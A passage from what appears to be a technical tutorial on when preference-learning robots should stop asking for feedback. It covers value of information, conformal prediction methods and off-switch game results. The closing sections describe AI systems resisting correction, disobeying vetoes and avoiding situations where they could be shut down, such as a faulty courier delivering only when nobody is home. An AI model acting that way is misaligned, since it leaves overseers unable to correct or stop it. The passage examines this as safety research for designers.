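4. Choose a main rule and a second rule that fails for different reasons. A regret bound and a check of the policy against fresh demonstrations make a good pair. If only one of them passes, look for a wrong assumption before collecting more feedback.
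5. Run the whole procedure on simulated teachers, including some who break the learner's assumptions, and then leave the settings alone.
6. Reserve an audit set of randomly drawn cases. Neither the learner nor its designers should use the answers until both rules have passed.
7. Record what the declaration covers: the start points, routes and household members, the features, β, ε and α, the posterior samples, and the number of deliveries before the next review. For a language model, the record should include how hard the policy may be optimised against the reward model.

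The usual values of ε and α can be far too lax in step 2. Under h1, a random choice of route has a regret of 3, so an ε of 0.3 allows a loss of up to 0.9 units per delivery. That adds up to as much as 9 units over ten deliveries, which is less than the cost of two questions, but 9,000 units over 10,000 deliveries, so a robot that will act more often needs a smaller ε.

The break-even α is the harm of a premature stop divided by the sum of that harm and the cost of a question. With a harm of 90,000 units and a question cost of 5, it is 0.99994, and a VaR at that level needs about 54,000 independent samples. Planning to revisit the decision greatly reduces the number of samples needed. If the designers review the policy every 100 deliveries and a review would reveal the mistake, the harm is at most 900 units, the break-even α is about 0.9945, and about 540 samples are enough.

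### What one more answer is worth

Suppose teaching leaves the courier with belief A. At the customary α of 0.95 its VaR is 0, so the regret rule stops. But the path has a 2% chance of being the wrong route by 9 units, and a reliable answer to the question "Is it h4?" would remove that risk:

```
expected return now, by the path:     0.96 × 10 + 0.02 × 9 + 0.02 × 0  =  9.78
expected return with the answer:      9.78 + 0.02 × 9                  =  9.96
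```

The difference is the 0.18 units per delivery calculated earlier for this question. Over 10,000 deliveries it comes to 1,800 units, so the question is worth asking at any lower price. In general,

```
value of a question  =  average over its answers of (best expected return given that answer)
                        −  best expected return now
```

As before, the learner should ask the question if this value, multiplied by the number of remaining runs, exceeds the cost of asking. The value can't be negative, because the learner can keep its old policy whatever the answer. It is zero when no answer would change the policy.

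A question takes 5 units, so the courier asks. Suppose the householder says no. The probability of h3 is now 2.04%, and h3 would mean a loss of 1 unit per delivery, so finding out whether it is true is worth 204 units. The courier asks about h3 and again hears no. Only h1 and h2 remain, and both favour the path, so asking which is true has no value, however many deliveries are left. The courier stops after two questions, which together took 10 units and had an expected benefit of 2,000.

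In harder cases, it helps to have a simple upper limit on the value of asking questions. An answer that revealed the entire reward would let the courier always choose the best route. If the current policy is the best one for the average reward, such an answer is worth exactly that policy's expected regret, which under belief A is 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 9 = 0.20 units per delivery. No series of questions can be worth more. With fewer than 25 deliveries left, the courier would gain less than 5 units from asking, so it should stop at once. The learner can estimate this limit by averaging the raw regrets over the samples it already uses for the VaR.

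The limit also guards against valuing questions one at a time. Suppose the householder can only compare routes, with β at 0.5. One comparison of the path with the road is worth nothing, because even the answer "road" raises the probability of h4 only to 15%, and the path is still the best choice on average. Two comparisons are worth 0.12 units per delivery, or about 1,200 in all, because two answers of "road" would change the route. A learner that considers only the next question may stop without asking it. An upper limit of 2,000 units shows the learner's designers that they should evaluate questions in batches.

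Unlike the other rules, this one requires an estimate of how many times the robot will act, an exchange rate between reward and the person's time, and a prediction of how each answer would change the learner's policy. Behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the reward, so the designers have to ask for the exchange rate, for instance by finding out how many questions the householder would answer to avoid one delivery by a second-best route.

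Most importantly, the rule needs accurate estimates of small probabilities. If a poor sampler gave h4 a probability of 0.2% instead of 2%, the question would seem to be worth 180 units, and if h4 were missing from the model, it would seem to be worth nothing. The value-of-information rule is therefore best used to decide whether to continue after the regret rule and the check against fresh demonstrations have passed, and it shouldn't override either of them.

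### Keeping the declaration provisional

A decision that the learner has enough feedback can become invalid, and it should be reviewed immediately after a new route opens, a new member joins the household, an emergency stop occurs, or the learner receives a correction that was unlikely under the posterior. Recomputing the bound may be enough after a new route opens, but the other events may mean that the posterior itself is out of date.

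Preferences can also change without any visible event. Suppose the household will start to need the path kept clear at some unknown point, and the courier asks a reliable question about it every T deliveries. At 5 units per question, the questions add 5 × 10,000/T units of loss over 10,000 deliveries. The change comes on average halfway between two questions, so the courier makes about T/2 bad deliveries, which add 9 units each. The total loss is smallest at T = 105, where the questions and the bad deliveries each add about 475 units. If the courier never asked again, the expected loss would be 45,000 units.

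Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agent keeps a written memory of what each user likes. It can ask before acting when an instruction is ambiguous, and take feedback after acting. In their example, it learns that a user called Kate likes Coke, and later brings her one when she is sleepy and would rather have tea. The agent had no reason to ask because its memory held a clear answer, so only Kate's complaint could correct it.

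The theorem covers T rounds in which the user's preferences change at most K times. If no round seems ambiguous to the agent, then without feedback after acting the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T. With such feedback, an agent that updates after its first mistake following each change makes a number of mistakes of order K. Asking beforehand deals with a different problem, the share γ of rounds in which even the agent's best guess would often be wrong. With k well-chosen questions on each of these rounds, each with m possible answers, an agent that does both makes a number of mistakes of the order of

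```
K + γ·T / m^k
```

With 10,000 rounds, five changes, a tenth of the rounds ambiguous and five yes-or-no questions in each ambiguous round, the formula gives 5 + 1,000/32, or about 36, ignoring constant factors. This doesn't count the 5,000 questions. The formula also assumes that the user notices each mistake and that one correction reveals the right action, but a courier learning from noisy comparisons would need several.

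The proof that mistakes grow with T applies to agents that ask only when they are unsure. A courier that asks every 105 deliveries asks even when it is certain, so it would discover the change without a complaint, though probably later than if a householder objected on the first day. Scheduled questions and a way to complain are both worth having, since people don't always see what a robot does or bother to report it.

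### Asking or halting in a single situation

A learner with a good general policy can still meet a case that its teaching didn't settle. In KnowNo, a method by Ren and colleagues, a robot asks a person for help when more than one of a language model's proposed steps meets a threshold set by conformal prediction. To set the threshold, the designers collect example scenarios and label the correct next step in each. They score each example as one minus the model's confidence in the correct step, then sort the scores from lowest to highest. With N examples and an allowed error rate e, the threshold is the score at place (N + 1)(1 − e), rounded up. With 400 examples and e = 0.15, this is the 341st score. In a new scenario, the robot keeps the options whose scores are no higher than the threshold.

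If the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the examples, the correct step is among the options kept at least 85% of the time. This rate is an average over possible sets of examples. To be 99% sure that one particular set gives at least 85%, the designers have to calibrate for an error of about 11% instead of 15%, using the same kind of binomial calculation that set the place for the VaR. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence by the correct step with the lowest confidence.

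The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the language model, because a robot with a worse model needs help more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85% correct plans, the robot needed help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% for a method that keeps the most likely options until their total confidence passes a limit. With GPT-3.5, an older model with a bias towards certain answer letters, the robot still reached the target but needed help in 86% of trials. The guarantee covers the plan but not its execution. The plan was right in 87% of the kitchen trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee also requires that people give correct help. Labelling 400 examples took 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

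KnowNo's threshold is fixed after calibration. Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, adjust theirs while the robot learns by imitation. When the robot is uncertain, it shows the teacher its planned action. The teacher can approve the plan, say which other instruction it would have suited, or demonstrate the right action. The designers choose what the threshold should hold steady:

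- sensitivity, the share of faulty plans about which the robot asks, if failures are costly;
- specificity, the share of good plans it carries out without asking, if questions are costly;
- a minimum success rate for robot and teacher together.

The robot also asks about some plans at random, however confident it is. Without these questions, it would have no labels for the plans it is confident in and could not tell how often they fail. If the threshold alone catches a share s of the faulty plans and the robot asks at random with probability p, the overall sensitivity is s + p(1 − s). With p = 0.2, a target of 0.9 requires s = 0.875. After deployment, the random questions can continue at a lower rate as an audit, provided the designers keep those answers out of training.

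In experiments on recognising handwritten digits, the method stayed close to all nine target levels that Luijkx and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.9. With a target sensitivity of 0.9, it also kept to the target in simulated packing tasks and while a real robot arm learned to insert bolts in a model engine from 150 demonstrations. No theorem guarantees that it will meet the target in a new task. The failure rate also depends on how often the robot's plans are faulty. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the robot misses a tenth of its faulty plans, so if a fifth of its plans are faulty, it will carry out a faulty plan in 2% of all cases.

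Both methods rely on a person being available to answer. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a learner that instead halts when the environment no longer behaves as it did during teaching. The learner has the expert's states and actions from the old environment, but only the expert's states from the new one.

Suppose the courier learned from demonstrations on dry days. The policies "always take the path" and "take the path unless it is icy, and then take the road" both fit those demonstrations, and they differ only when the path is icy. In SeqRejectron, a method from Goel and colleagues, the learner follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and checks it against a small set of others that also fit, called validators. It halts as soon as a validator would act differently.

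Few validators are needed. If 20 validators and one rival policy are drawn at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry the rival is the first of the 21 to disagree with the learner's policy at most one time in 21. By the minimax theorem from game theory, there is therefore a way to choose sets of 20 validators that works against every rival, including the expert's unknown policy. On average, a set reacts too late on at most 5% of the observed routes.

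Goel and colleagues prove that the learner seldom halts in the old environment and that its regret before halting in the new one is small. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner needs on the order of log(number of candidate policies)/ε² demonstrations. This number doesn't grow with the length of the task as long as the total cost of a run stays bounded. Checking each step separately would multiply it by the square of the task's length, or by 10,000 for a task of 100 steps.

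The regret here is relative to the expert, as in the older worst-case bounds. It also excludes everything after the halt, so a courier that stops in the middle of the road meets the definition, and designers have to supply a safe way to halt. The learner must also have observed the expert in the new conditions, so the householder must have gone out on some icy days.

### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

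If a learner stops asking for feedback and replaces its posterior with a single best reward, it also loses its incentive to let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the person's reward, which it doesn't know exactly. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for the decision is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan might be good or bad. A robot that is certain gains nothing from waiting, and it expects to do worse by waiting if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

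The courier can announce the path and let the householder veto it, in which case it takes the road. This table gives the expected gain per delivery from waiting for the householder's decision:

| Courier's belief | Householder never errs | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief A | +0.18 | +0.10 | −0.23 |
| Certain of h1 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

If the householder never errs, the gain under belief A is 0.18, the same as the value of settling h4, because the veto supplies the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this connection with the value of information. At β = 0.5, mistaken vetoes of a good route lose more value than the rare correct veto saves. The row for a courier that has rounded belief A to "h1" has no positive entries, although the courier has the same evidence. Designers should therefore keep the posterior after a declaration, including the improbable rewards.

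Making the courier less certain than its evidence warrants can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, and that this loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person can make mistakes, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone. The table shows that uncertainty isn't always sufficient.

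Even a person who never errs may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which of two operating systems is running, and only the assistant knows which system the code fits. If the assistant always asks, they average at most 1 point. If it runs the older type of code without asking, because that type does little damage when it fails, they average 1.75. A courier that sees ice on the path is in a similar position if the householder decides from indoors. When one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision, so the courier should report the ice along with its question.

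### Deference under a wrong model

The incentive to defer comes from the learner's own model, so it can vanish when that model is wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence about the reward. The second robot does better if people make mistakes and its model is right, but only because it sometimes disobeys. For example, at β = 0.5 the courier with belief A would take the path despite one veto and defer only after the second.

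In simulations with ten reward features, a learner that lacked some of them obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A learner with extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the learner too many features rather than too few.

One proposed test has the robot obey every order for an initial period, which was ten orders in the experiment. For each order, the robot finds the reward that best explains that order alone and checks whether the order is the best action under that reward. It nearly always should be, unless the robot's model contains no reward that makes the order sensible. If the check often fails, the robot keeps obeying after the initial period. A robot with this test did better than one without it when the model was missing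 features, and just as well when none were missing.

The test would miss the householder who works nights. An order to take the road makes sense under h4 and an order to take the path makes sense under h1, so each order passes when the courier examines it alone. The courier can detect the problem only by comparing many answers with the forecasts of a single hypothesis.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a shutdown command should not depend on the learner's model at all. In his example, a risky action earns 2 or loses 50, with equal probability, and a safe action earns 1. One system in ten has a programming error that makes it count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty system is uncertain which outcome will follow, but it values both above the safe action's 1, so no order can change its choice. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers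 the average by 2.5. No action earns more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. A shutdown command that the system weighs as evidence doesn't help, because the system still values the risky action more.

If the designers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This earns 1 with a sound system and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The designers then have to verify one small module instead of the whole prior and reward model. Carey objects to partial remedies because a system protected against some errors in its model will still resist correction when the model has other errors. This objection applies to the test by Milli and colleagues.

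Carey also describes a gap in hard-coding, which is that a faulty system may avoid situations in which anyone can shut it down. For example, a faulty courier robot might deliver only when nobody is at home. Rewarding the system for shutting down could fix this, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. If the reward is large, sound systems also shut down and achieve nothing. If it only matches what the system expects to lose by shutting down, the slightest benefit from avoiding the switch brings the problem back. Designers can check for this behavior by measuring how often someone is in a position to stop the robot, and comparing the results before and after each policy change.
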